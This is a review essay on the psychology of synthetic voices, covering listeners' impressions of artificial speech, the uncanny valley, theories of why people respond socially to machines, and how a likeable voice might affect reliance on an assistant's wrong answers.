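To separate the effect of speech from that of the words, the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley kept the words the same in four experiments published in 2016. People had written some of the scripts, and computer programs had generated others. Some participants read a script, others heard an actor read it aloud, and all judged whether a human or a computer had written it.

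People who heard a script were more likely to think a human had written it than people who read it, whether the real author was a person or a machine.

Participants who watched a subtitled video of someone performing a script were no more likely to infer a human author than those who only read it. In the final experiment, Schroeder and Epley removed the natural variation in pace and intonation from the spoken reading, and speech lost its advantage over text. Apparently the prosody, rather than sound alone, made the author seem human.

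The experiments differ slightly from talking to Alexa, because participants had to guess who the author was, whereas Alexa's users already know they are dealing with a machine. A voice may also suggest a personality more easily than it suggests a human author, since Nass and Lee's students heard extroversion in a plainly artificial voice.

Speech also improves impressions of real people. Lavan and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged a job candidate more employable after hearing the candidate speak than after reading the same words, and were less inclined to dehumanise political opponents they could hear. They expect convincing synthetic voices to have similar effects. The prediction is reasonable for listeners who believe the voice is a person's, but less certain for those who know it is synthetic.

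### Adding a face

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI supporters with and without a visible body. Ten people with training in psychology played a distressed first-year student and talked to each of four versions of the system for five to seven minutes. Two versions were only a voice, and two appeared on screen as a virtual human.

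Trust averaged 7.5 out of 10 for the voice-only versions and 7.05 for the virtual humans. The researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. If the 20 ratings of each format are treated as independent, which is only roughly right, the difference has a standard error of about half a point, so it could easily be chance. The gap was wider when participants rated how well the conversation had dealt with their concerns, at 8.15 for voice only and 7.2 for the virtual humans, but ten people are too few to tell whether that gap is real.

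One of the voice-only versions ran on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, while the virtual humans came from another company, Soul Machines. The formats may well have differed in the sound of the voice and the speed of the replies, as well as in whether they had a face.

The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant said a friendly face made it easier to talk, while another found the virtual human's negative expressions distressing. Some people felt less pressure with a voice alone, and one said it let them "imagine someone they trusted". Adding a face takes away that freedom, which will be a loss for users who dislike the face.

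*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of body and voice more clearly. The researchers made videos of a smart speaker and a humanoid robot, each with four voices that differed in how human they sounded. Both the body and the voice affected how human-like the machine seemed to viewers, and the voice may have mattered more. Neither had a significant effect on trust.

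Bodies may still affect trust, since viewers only watched someone else's interaction and the effect could be too small for one experiment to detect. Haresamudram and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, in which human-like features moderately increased trust in robots. They also cite a study of banking chatbots in which people found a highly intelligent chatbot more human-like when it had no visible form than when it had a poorly designed one.

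### The body a listener imagines

Listeners can imagine a body for a voice they only hear. In *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022) had 165 people in Austria listen to a talk about the history and technology of robots. Each person heard one of five female-sounding voices, which the researchers said belonged to a new service robot. Participants were not shown a robot, but afterwards they described how they pictured it and gave it a name.

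One person who heard one of the two most realistic voices wrote "female, white/light skin, blue eyes, young, cold". Someone who heard a less realistic voice imagined "Metal and plastic case, screen with text, nothing human". Four evaluators scored the descriptions from 1 for a very mechanical body to 5 for a very human one. The median was 3.5 for the two most realistic voices and 2.5 for the other three.

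More than half of the participants whose answers the researchers analysed gave the robot a human first name, such as Julia or Barbara, and about a third chose something mechanical, such as T380. Of these participants, 34 heard a real woman's voice and 129 heard one of four synthetic voices. Even if all 34 chose a human name, at least 52 of the 129, or 40 per cent, must have done so too. Some may have done so because companies have taught people to expect a woman's name on a talking machine.

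Listeners could picture a body from a synthetic voice when the researchers asked them for a name and a description, but this doesn't show that people do so whenever they use Siri.

### Do people learn these judgements from faces?

A sighted listener's impression of a voice might depend on bodies she has seen, even when no body is in view. After watching many large, confident men speak in deep voices, she could have learned to associate deep voices with size and confidence. If so, people who have been blind from birth should judge voices differently from sighted people.

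Oleszkiewicz, Pisanski and colleagues (2016), in *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, tested this with 27 blind adults and 23 sighted ones. Of the blind participants, 25 had been blind from birth and two had lost their sight within a month of birth. The researchers recorded four men and four women saying five vowels, then made a higher and a lower version of each recording. The two versions averaged 251 and 190 Hz for the women (nearly five semitones apart) and 137 and 82 Hz for the men (about nine). Each participant rated either the men's or the women's voices on seven-point scales, and the sighted ones kept their eyes closed.

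Blind and sighted people both found the lower-pitched versions of the voices more competent and more trustworthy. Both groups also found the higher versions of the women's voices warmer, while pitch made no difference to how warm the men's voices seemed. The researchers detected no difference between the two groups in judgements of competence or warmth.

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues found one difference between blind and sighted listeners, in how trustworthy the women sounded. Lowering the pitch raised the sighted listeners' ratings by about 1.1 points but the blind listeners' by only 0.3. The researchers suggest that blind people, who often have to rely on others, may be more careful about trusting someone because of their voice. The difference may also be due to chance, because only 28 people rated the women's voices and the other five comparisons showed no such difference.

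With groups this small, the study could have missed moderate differences on the other traits as well. Still, the results make it unlikely that people need to see faces to learn what a voice suggests about character. The judgements could still be learned rather than inborn, because blind people get to know the owners of the voices they hear and pick up the same stereotypes in conversation as everyone else.

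The recordings were of human voices. The effect of pitch on perceived competence may not carry over to synthetic voices, since Shiramizu and colleagues found no significant effect in those.

### The uncanny valley

Even if listeners don't need a body to hear personality and emotion in a voice, they might still need the voice to sound as if it could come from one. But a voice that sounds almost human might put them off. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human. Liking then drops sharply and people find the robots eerie. It recovers once a robot is practically indistinguishable from a person. Mori's idea became known as the uncanny valley because the drop looks like a valley on a graph of liking against human-likeness.

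Psychologists have several explanations for this eeriness. People may feel uneasy when they can't decide whether something is human. They may also be disturbed by features that don't belong together, such as a human voice coming from something they know to be a robot. The second explanation has an awkward implication for voice assistants. Because users know they are talking to a machine, the most human voice should be the eeriest.

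Schreibelmayr and Mara's experiment tests that prediction, because they told everyone that the voice was a robot's. They removed the breaths from the real woman's recording to make this believable. The table shows average ratings out of 5 from the 163 people they kept in the analysis.

| Voice | Human-likeness | Eeriness | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real woman | 3.85 | 2.14 | 4.06 |
| Amazon TTS | 2.19 | 2.41 | 3.15 |
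| Older Microsoft TTS | 1.99 | 2.82 | 2.64 |
| Amazon TTS, pitch raised | 1.65 | 3.32 | 1.90 |
| Amazon TTS, metallic echo | 1.52 | 3.45 | 2.16 |

The more human a voice sounded, the less eerie it was. The real woman's voice was the least eerie, even though it should have clashed most with the idea of a robot.

Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020), in *The Human Takes It All*, expected to find an uncanny valley but didn't. Their 95 participants rated clips of a real woman, IBM's Watson TTS and the TTS voice of the humanoid robot Sophia. On seven-point scales, the human voice scored 6.5 for human-likeness and its speaker 1.9 for eeriness. Both synthetic voices scored about 3 for human-likeness and 3.8 for eeriness. Listeners disagreed about how human each synthetic voice sounded, and for each extra point of human-likeness a listener gave it, that listener's eeriness rating was about two-thirds of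 a point lower.

These results are good news for designers, but neither experiment tested almost human voices, where the valley should be. Schreibelmayr and Mara had no voice with an average between 2.2 and 3.9, and Kühne and colleagues had none between 3 and 6.5. *Is there an uncanny valley for speech?* (2024) had the same problem. All of its synthetic voices averaged below 50 per cent for human-likeness, so it drew no conclusion about a valley.

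In *Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley*, Diel and Lewis (2024) asked fifty psychology students to rate ordinary human voices, synthetic voices, and voices that were human but not quite right. This last group included recordings of people with voice disorders, such as vocal fold paralysis, and normal recordings that the researchers had distorted.

This time the ratings did show a valley, but the disordered and distorted human voices produced it. The synthetic voices alone did not. The students' difficulty in deciding whether a voice was human didn't predict how uncanny they found it, which counts against the first explanation. Diel and Lewis think that people dislike departures from a kind of sound they know well. In support, they found that the same distortion made human speech more uncanny than it made cats' meows.

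Their synthetic voices included old ones, such as Microsoft Sam and an imitation of Stephen Hawking's, and none was a clone of a particular person's voice. If their explanation is right, an assistant with a very realistic voice could still unsettle people by laughing at the wrong moment or breathing in the middle of a word, because listeners would hear a human voice that had something wrong with it.

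### What a more human sound adds

Sounding more human generally helps. Participants in Kühne and colleagues' study rated the real woman's voice 5.8 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the two synthetic voices about 3.3. But the woman was also easier to understand, and her delivery was better in many other ways, so sounding human may explain only part of the difference.

One participant said of a synthetic voice, "It is like my toaster is speaking to me". Others liked hearing the woman breathe or open her mouth before a sentence, and said they could imagine a person talking. One complained that an artificial voice ran on like "one long word" without stopping for breath. People seem to notice the small noises a body makes when it speaks, even when they can't see the speaker.

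A voice can evidently make a good impression without a body, and even when listeners clearly hear that it is artificial. In *Is there an uncanny valley for speech?*, listeners rated synthetic voices with reduced pitch variation about twice as highly for being pleasant and friendly as for being like a human.

How much realism matters may depend on the job. Schreibelmayr and Mara asked participants in which roles they would accept the robot they had heard. On a five-point scale, acceptance averaged 4.1 for information and navigation, 2.0 for care and 1.7 for companionship. People who found the voice more human-like were more accepting in every role. The link was strongest for care, with a correlation of 0.39, and weakest for navigation, at 0.22, but the margins of error overlap. Most people who heard the real woman's voice were still reluctant to have a robot as a companion.

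### How human do synthetic voices sound now?

The voices in those experiments are several years old. Lavan and colleagues used newer ones in October 2024, and some of their listeners could not tell them from real people. After listeners rated the voices for trustworthiness and dominance, the researchers asked them which were human. The artificial voices were either "generic", imitating nobody in particular, or clones, each made from about four minutes of a real speaker's recordings. In a third experiment, the researchers skipped the trait ratings and mixed all the voices together. The table shows how often the 50 listeners in each experiment called a voice human.

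| Voices in the experiment | Real speakers | Clones | Generic voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners took clones for human about as often as they did real people, and generic voices much less often. They called 81 per cent of the real speakers' recordings human when the alternatives were generic voices, but only 62 per cent of the same recordings when the alternatives were clones. How human a voice sounds therefore depends partly on what else people have just heard, perhaps because listeners who couldn't hear an obvious difference began to doubt voices they would otherwise have accepted.

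The researchers made the test hard for listeners. They removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every clip, including some of the sounds that Kühne and colleagues' participants had found most human. They also replaced any synthetic clip that had an obvious fault. Each clip was a single sentence, whereas an assistant that talks for ten minutes has many more chances to put the stress on the wrong word.

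A study from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics seems to point the other way. In *Perception of Humanness Is Affected by Speech Content* (2026), Janniek Wester and Pauline Larrouy-Maestri had eight people and eight TTS voices say short German sentences. They also recorded versions with scrambled word order, invented words, or both. Forty German speakers rated the TTS voices as less human overall than the real ones. Measurements showed that the two kinds of voice also differed in voice quality and in how their pitch and loudness changed.

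The two teams agree more than they seem to, since both found that people can hear a difference between real speakers and ordinary TTS voices. Lavan and colleagues' main result concerns clones, which copy one real person's voice, while the German study describes its voices only as TTS. The choice of software also matters. In a piece for the translation company Translated, Larrouy-Maestri writes that some systems in her earlier research were obviously synthetic while others fooled people. Whether synthetic voices sound human therefore varies, even among voices made in the same year.

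What a voice says also affects how human it sounds. German speakers found the scrambled and invented sentences less human, even when a real person spoke them. *Human or Machine?* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, reports no such effect in a second experiment with 40 Spanish and 40 Turkish speakers who knew no German. These listeners also found the synthetic voices more human than native speakers did, though they could still generally tell them from real ones. Kühne and colleagues similarly found that non-native English speakers rated the synthetic voices as more human-like. Someone who uses an assistant in a second language may miss flaws that a native speaker would catch.

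Listeners seem to register how human a voice sounds almost at once. Wester, Scharinger and colleagues (2026) reported at a conference in April that ratings of humanness were related to brain activity from 78 milliseconds after a voice began, while activity related to social traits came later. If that holds up, people have already registered that an assistant sounds artificial by the time they hear it as friendly or bossy.

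### Older listeners

Larrouy-Maestri says that in her group's studies, older adults consistently hear computer-generated voices as more human than younger people do. In one of these studies, Bruder and colleagues' experiment with emotional voices, participants correctly identified only 55 per cent of the AI voices. Older participants found it harder to tell the AI voices from the human ones, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2025).

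The researchers don't yet know why and are planning to study it. One possibility is age-related hearing loss, which affects high frequencies most and could hide small differences in timbre. Older people may also have had less practice with synthetic voices, or may expect them to sound like the robotic ones of the 1980s and so mistake anything smoother for a person.

Most of the participants in this research were fairly young, so the findings may not apply to older listeners. The average age was 19 in Diel and Lewis's first experiment, 26 in Schreibelmayr and Mara's, 28 in Kühne and colleagues' and between 36 and 39 in Lavan and colleagues'. A voice that these listeners found only half convincing might sound entirely human to a 75-year-old.

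## Why do people respond this way when they know better?

People probably respond this way for more than one reason. They learn to judge voices by listening to other people, and those habits seem to carry over to machines. People may also treat an assistant as a character, as they would a puppet. Researchers disagree mainly about how much of this people do without thinking about it.

### Social habits

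In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford proposed that people apply social rules to computers that show human-like cues, without believing the computers are people. They called this theory "computers are social actors", or CASA. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, explain the habit by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people came to respond to social behaviour automatically. They can stop themselves, but it takes effort, and they are less likely to manage it when tired or busy. Reeves and Nass compare this to watching a frightening film, where reminding yourself that it's only a film helps but makes the plot hard to follow.

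They also tell a story about the entertainer Shari Lewis, who took her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, to a US congressional hearing on television violence. After the puppet "spoke", a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, and none of the senators laughed straight away.

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) call such responses mindless, a term they take from the psychologist Ellen Langer. It means reacting to a familiar cue while ignoring the rest of the situation. In Langer's best-known experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she added "because I have to make copies", though this barely explained her request. In CASA, a computer's voice is a similar cue, and people respond to it socially while ignoring that it comes from a machine.

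The classic evidence is a 1994 experiment on politeness by Nass and his colleagues. People tend to be kinder about a teacher's work when the teacher asks for their opinion than when somebody else does. In the experiment, a computer taught students, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students who then rated it on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who rated it on an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5.

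Other early experiments suggest that people respond to the voice more than to the machine it comes from. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* reports that experienced computer users treated different voices as different agents. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) describes a related experiment in which people heard a computer's evaluation of a session. Changing the voice had more effect on how accurate and fair they found the evaluation than changing the computer did.

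These people were probably not thinking of the programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this by giving everyone the same interaction but telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If everyone already had a programmer in mind, the two groups should have responded the same way, but they responded differently.

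If CASA is right, distracted people should treat an assistant more socially than people who have time to think. Finding that distraction made no difference, or had the opposite effect, would count against the theory. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with Alexa's voice, people who were busy talking to the bot responded less to its expressiveness than people who weren't. That hints at the opposite effect, but the study did not set out to test CASA.

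### The politeness experiment, repeated

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, using the original scripts. This time both groups rated the tutor 5.7 on average.

The original experiment had only ten people in each of these two groups, and its statistics imply a difference of about one and a half standard deviations. Based on Heyselaar's larger sample, the difference is unlikely to be more than about a third of a standard deviation.

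Heyselaar concludes that CASA applies only to technology that is still new. That would contradict Reeves and Nass, who claimed that everyone responds socially to media, including experts. But Heyselaar did not test a newer technology for comparison, so the experiment can't show that novelty made the difference. The 1994 result may instead have been due to chance.

The participants may also have been polite to both computers. Heyselaar points out that people now tend to assume computers are connected, so the participants may have thought the tutor would have access to their answers whichever computer they used. Both groups' scores were close to the polite score from 1994, which fits this explanation, but the participants may just have liked the tutor. Heyselaar had no human tutor for comparison, so we don't know whether they would have been politer to a person.

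The tutor in this experiment communicated only in text. Nass and his colleagues had also tested one that spoke, and a voice may well provoke a stronger response. In Lombard and Xu's revised version of CASA, a human-sounding voice can produce a social response on its own, as can a face, gaze, gestures and a human or animal shape. Written language and machine-sounding voices are weaker cues. So people who aren't polite to a silent desktop computer might still respond socially to ChatGPT's voice.

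Lombard and Xu revised the theory partly because the original had no explicit propositions to test. Their version would be weakened if people responded no more socially to a convincing voice than to text. Schroeder and Epley's experiments support it on this point, because people were more likely to think a human had written a script when they heard it than when they read it.

Attempts to repeat CASA's findings about voices have had mixed results. Jones and Zellou found no significant gender stereotyping of their computer tutor, though students did penalise a foreign accent. Studies have not consistently replicated Nass and Lee's finding that people prefer a voice with a personality like their own. *One size fits all?* reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. These results are hard to reconcile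 with a universal, automatic response, though CASA could still be right about some cues and situations.

### Mindless or mindful?

If the response is mindless, people may not report it when asked. Kim and Sundar tried to address this in 2012 by asking users of a health website two kinds of question. They measured *mindful* anthropomorphism, a considered belief that something has human characteristics, by asking directly how human-like the site was. They measured *mindless* anthropomorphism by asking how well words such as "likeable", "sociable" and "friendly" described the site. They concluded that the users' anthropomorphism was mostly mindless.

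The indirect questions are hard to interpret, though. Many people would call a well-designed website friendly and mean only that it was easy to use, and the same problem affects ratings of voices.

*The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies*, from the University of Florida, describes earlier findings on mindful and mindless anthropomorphism as mixed. Lombard and Xu think both occur. A user might say "sorry" to Alexa without thinking and later decide, after some thought, that it has a kind of personality.

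### Using what one knows about people

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that lead people to anthropomorphise. The first is that people know much more about humans than about other agents, so knowledge of humans comes to mind first. The second is that people want to understand and predict what an agent will do. The third is that they want company.

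People can easily apply their knowledge of humans to a voice assistant. When it pauses, few users know how the speech model produced the pause, but they all know what hesitation can mean in a person. People may also do this because they want to predict what an assistant will say, and current assistants don't always give the same answer twice. In *Making sense by making sentient* (2010), Waytz and colleagues found that people were more likely to attribute a mind to gadgets that seemed unpredictable.

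Unlike the original CASA, this theory can explain why some people anthropomorphise more than others, and why the same person does so more at some times. It would be weakened if people who understood an assistant well, could predict its answers and had plenty of company anthropomorphised it just as much as everyone else. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, object that people can credit a machine with human traits without knowing how to interact with it. Someone may decide that Alexa can think a bit but hardly feel, and still be unsure whether to thank it.

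If people use whatever knowledge comes to mind, a description of a system should affect what they think it can do. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 470 Americans. Some watched no video, and the rest watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The three videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. All participants then rated on seven-point scales how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

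| Type of capacity | Companion video | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers left those out. A second experiment, nine months later with 604 people, gave a similar result.

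Even after the video about AI companions, the average rating for emotional capacities was close to the bottom of the scale, so most people evidently didn't think that language models have rich emotional lives. Some may also have guessed from the video what the researchers wanted to hear.

Believing that the models had more of a mind did not make people trust them more. In the first experiment, trust in the models' answers averaged 4.31 out of 7 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. In the second, participants answered eight hard factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta, which sometimes gave wrong answers or contradicted itself. They gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had watched. When Theta contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57 per cent of the time, compared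 with 62 per cent for participants as a whole.

These experiments show that people's beliefs about a system depend partly on how others describe it. Amazon's comparison of Alexa+ to "an insightful friend" may therefore influence what customers think the system can do before they hear it speak. The language models in the experiments communicated in text, so the results don't show how a friendly voice might change the effect of describing a system as a companion.

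### Habits from listening to people

Another explanation is that people judge synthetic voices the way they have always judged human ones. It covers only the impressions a voice makes, not why people are polite to a silent computer.

In the 1980s, the phonetician John Ohala proposed one such habit, which he called the frequency code. Larger animals usually have longer, thicker vocal folds and so make lower sounds. Ohala argued that low pitch therefore came to suggest size and threat, while high pitch came to suggest smallness and harmlessness. Dogs, for example, growl at intruders and whine when they want to be let in.

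This would explain why Shiramizu and colleagues could make a synthetic voice sound more dominant by lowering its pitch. The software has no vocal folds, but listeners respond as if the sound came from something large. The frequency code makes no clear prediction about trust, because a large stranger may be a threat or a protector.

Carlos Gussenhoven, another phonetician, proposed the effort code. Speakers who care about what they are saying tend to put more effort into it, which makes their pitch move more and their pronunciation clearer. Listeners may then hear large pitch movements as enthusiasm or a wish to help. Gussenhoven was mainly concerned with pitch movement, though Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues connect the effort code with fast speech. The effort code fits the evidence that voices with more pitch variation sound more extroverted and slightly kinder, though the effects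 are small.

Neither code explains why students thought a Spanish-accented tutor was less competent. They must have learned that association, perhaps from other people's prejudices, and then applied it to a machine.

### How little sound is enough?

Listeners can form some impressions from very little sound. In *The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices*, Lavan (2023) cut recordings of 100 people saying "ah" to six lengths, from 25 to 800 milliseconds. The shortest clips contain about three vibrations of a typical man's vocal folds, or five or six of a woman's. Each of 618 British listeners heard clips of one length and rated them for three of nine characteristics.

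Lavan measured how well the listeners agreed, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For dominance, agreement was above 0.8 even with the shortest clips. For trustworthiness, it rose from 0.64 with 25-millisecond clips to 0.78 with 800-millisecond clips. Agreement about how educated, posh or professional someone sounded was below 0.4 with the shortest clips and rose above 0.7 only with longer ones.

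Some of the early agreement about dominance probably came from hearing whether the speaker was a man or a woman. Among the women's voices alone, agreement about dominance rose gradually, and ratings of the shortest clips had no clear relation to ratings of the longest.

These figures also describe the average ratings of roughly 30 people, as alpha does in Shiramizu and colleagues' experiment. The same conversion gives a typical correlation between two listeners' trustworthiness ratings of only about 0.06 at 25 milliseconds and 0.11 at 800 milliseconds. Agreement may be low partly because a single vowel contains none of the melody of speech.

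The clip lasted 25 milliseconds, but listeners had longer than that to decide, so the experiment shows how much sound they needed, not how fast they formed an impression. It also used only human voices. Still, if a fragment of a vowel is enough to suggest dominance, an assistant will probably make some impression before it finishes its first word.

People may still hear personality and emotion in a voice after noticing that it is artificial, since brain recordings by Wester and colleagues suggest that people register how human a voice sounds before they hear social traits in it.

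Fan and Liu's experiment suggests that these habits are only part of the explanation, because listeners reported less empathy and trust when they thought the speaker was an AI. If habits were the whole explanation, a recording should get the same response whatever people believe about its source. Beliefs about the speaker evidently affect how people respond to a voice, even if they don't change how it sounds.

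### Playing along with a character

Clark and Fischer argue that people can respond socially to a machine without being fooled by it. They say people treat social robots as depictions, like statues, film roles and puppets. They include Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in this category. The senator who asked about Lamb Chop's opinion may have been playing along, knowing that it was a puppet.

A depiction involves three things that people can keep apart in their minds. For a voice assistant, these would be the equipment that makes the sound, the sound heard as someone speaking, and the character the listener imagines. A user who complains that Alexa has gone offline is talking about the equipment, while one who says Alexa is in a good mood is talking about the character.

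The distinction between the character and the machine helps explain some otherwise odd results. In a study that Clark and Fischer describe, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a talking robot called Robovie. Sixty per cent said it had feelings, and 89 per cent said a person could sell it. These answers contradict each other if both are about the same thing, but not if the feelings belong to the character and the sale involves only the machine.

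People can also switch quickly between treating a robot as a person and treating it as a machine. A robot serving water to three Danes said "Cheers!" in English, and one of them raised her glass and said "Cheers" back. Then, still looking at the robot, she spoke to her friends in Danish, which would have been rude in front of a person who didn't speak it.

Not everyone responds socially to machines. When a robot greeted people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78 per cent greeted it back, but only 40 per cent answered a talking wheelchair in a laboratory. Clark and Fischer argue that social responses can't be automatic if people vary this much.

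That argument works well for greetings but less well for impressions. Someone who ignores a robot's "hello" may still think it sounded friendly, and Reeves and Nass accept that people can override their first response. Clark and Fischer themselves say that people process speech automatically once they are fluent in a language. People probably can't help forming an impression of a voice but have more choice about whether to answer it politely.

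In *People treat social robots as real social agents*, Eng, Yam and Gray (2023) object that the idea of a depiction matters little once people are face to face with a robot. They argue that visitors to a haunted house know the werewolf is an actor but still scream when it chases them. They also cite an experiment in which a robotic cat begged people not to switch it off, and some of them apologised to it or explained that they had to.

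But the visitors don't call the police, and someone can apologise to a cat while playing along. Eng and colleagues' argument also relies heavily on robots having bodies, which makes it less relevant to voice assistants. They contrast robots with film characters, who stay behind a screen and can't chase anyone, but Alexa can't chase anyone either.

Rueben (2023) warns in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult* that people's reports of their own thinking could be incomplete or wrong, so asking them whether they are pretending may not settle the matter. Malle and Zhao (2023) distinguish whether robots *are* depictions from whether people think of them that way.

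The depiction account has the most trouble explaining effects that people don't notice. Students in Nass and Lee's study said they were more inclined to buy a book when the voice reading the reviews matched their own personality. It is hard to see how knowingly playing along would produce this effect.

Treating a voice as a character can also cause harm. Clark and Fischer point out that such characters can do real things. If a robot plays football with a child, its kicks are real. Similarly, a user may regard an assistant's personality as make-believe and still follow its directions to the wrong airport.

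### Just answering the question

A more sceptical possibility is that people hear no personality in a machine until a researcher asks about it. Given ten boxes for rating how extroverted a voice is, most people will tick one out of politeness. They may also guess what the researcher hopes to find.

This could explain some of the trait ratings, but it doesn't easily explain effects that depend on a comparison participants can't make. In Nass and Lee's first experiment, each student heard only one voice, so they could not have known that the researchers were comparing matched voices with mismatched ones. Unprompted social behaviour is also evidence against this explanation. About half of the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist in a university building began with a greeting, according to a study that Clark and Fischer cite.

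### Disclosure, long use and loneliness

The explanations lead to different predictions about how people respond to an assistant's voice when they are told it is artificial, have used the assistant for months, or are lonely. Most of the predictions below are inferences from how each explanation works.

| Explanation | Telling people it's a machine | Long use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASA, original version | Little effect unless people keep it in mind | Little change | No special role |
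| CASA, only for new technology | Little effect at first | Social responses fade | No special role |
| Three factors | Some effect, if it changes what comes to mind | Weaker as the system becomes familiar and predictable | More anthropomorphism |
| Habits from human voices | Voice sounds the same, though people may respond to it differently | Little change in first impressions | No special role |
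| Depiction | Little effect, because people already know | Depends on whether they still want to play along | No clear prediction |
| Answering the question | Little effect on ratings | Little change in ratings | No special role |

Most of the explanations allow people to hear a personality in a voice they know is artificial, as the students in Nass and Lee's study did, so telling people that a voice is artificial does little to show which explanation is right. A label may still change how people respond to what they hear, as it did in Fan and Liu's experiment.

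Some evidence suggests that the response fades with long use. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated it lower for intimacy and likeability with each conversation. Among people who had watched the companion video in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, those who had already worked through Theta's answers credited language models with less cognitive ability (5.41) than those who had not (5.83). Both results fit the three-factor theory and the view that CASA applies only to new technology, but they might also reflect disappointment with a dull chatbot or an unreliable model.

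People may also develop separate habits for dealing with machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision of CASA in which users gradually replace the social rules they learned from people with rules they learn from talking to machines. Someone who has used Alexa for years may bark orders at it without feeling rude, as automatically as she says "please" to a waiter.

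Only the three-factor theory gives loneliness a clear role. Epley, Akalis and colleagues found that lonelier people attributed more of a mind to gadgets such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner (*Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*, 2008). But the participants were judging descriptions of gadgets, and a lonely person might respond differently to an assistant that talks back.

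## Does a likeable voice lead people to rely on wrong answers?

A likeable voice may lead people to rely on wrong answers, but the evidence is limited. A pleasant voice can sway which of two meals people choose, and a warm writing style seems to make people agree more often with a chatbot that is wrong. But when researchers gave people the same spoken medical advice in a human-like voice and a mechanical one, they found no difference in how often people changed their minds.

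### Trusting an assistant and acting on its answer

Trust is the attitude that a system is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance means acting on what the system says, so they have to measure it by what people do. Trust and reliance often don't match. Someone who thinks Siri is unreliable may still drive to a chemist that Siri says is open because ringing to check is a bother, while someone who trusts Siri may ring anyway. So we can't tell from the ratings of trustworthy-sounding voices in earlier experiments whether the same listeners would act on an answer.

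Over-reliance means acting on what an assistant says when it is wrong or unfit for the task. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting right answers. A simple measure of over-reliance is the share of the assistant's wrong answers that a user accepts, so someone who accepts everything has a rate of 100 per cent, even if the assistant is hardly ever wrong.

A user who accepts a wrong answer from an assistant may have already believed it. To measure the assistant's influence, some experiments ask people for their own answer first, then give the advice and count how many switch.

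Over-reliance and under-reliance are both common. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI assistance without a voice, reports over-reliance of 35 to 37 per cent and under-reliance of 41 to 42 per cent on one question-answering task. The lower figure in each range comes from people who also had to report how much they trusted the AI, and the higher from people who didn't, so asking about trust seems to change behaviour very little.

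### When a warmer voice would help

In an invented example, a company gives its assistant a warmer voice and changes nothing else. Users then accept 90 per cent of its right answers, up from 80 per cent, and 45 per cent of its wrong ones, up from 30 per cent.

Over-reliance has risen from 30 to 45 per cent, but under-reliance has fallen from 20 to 10 per cent. Whether users end up better off depends on how often the assistant is right. The table shows the new voice's effect per 1,000 questions.

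| Assistant's accuracy | Extra right answers accepted | Extra wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 80 | 30 |
| 90% | 90 | 15 |

If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, and rejecting an answer does neither, the warmer voice helps users overall only when more than 60 per cent of the assistant's answers are right.

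Many wrong answers do more harm than that. If accepting a wrong answer costs *c* times as much as accepting a right one gains, and the assistant is right with probability *p*, the warmer voice helps only when

0.10*p* > 0.15*c*(1 − *p*)

which is the same as *p* > 1.5*c* / (1 + 1.5*c*). For a film's running time, *c* might be about 1, and the threshold is the 60 per cent in the table. For the dose of a medicine, *c* could easily be 10, and the assistant would have to be right about 94 per cent of the time. The same voice could therefore be good for users who ask about films and bad for users who ask about pills, and it would raise over-reliance by the same amount in both cases.

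The invented voice mostly makes users readier to accept any answer, without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The odds of accepting a right answer rise from 4:1 to 9:1, and the odds of accepting a wrong one rise from about 0.4:1 to about 0.8:1, so both roughly double. A voice that made users accept only wrong answers more often would be worse for them at any level of accuracy. To tell which kind of voice they are studying, researchers need to measure responses to right and wrong answers in the same experiment, and most haven't.

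### Does a good first impression survive a bad partner?

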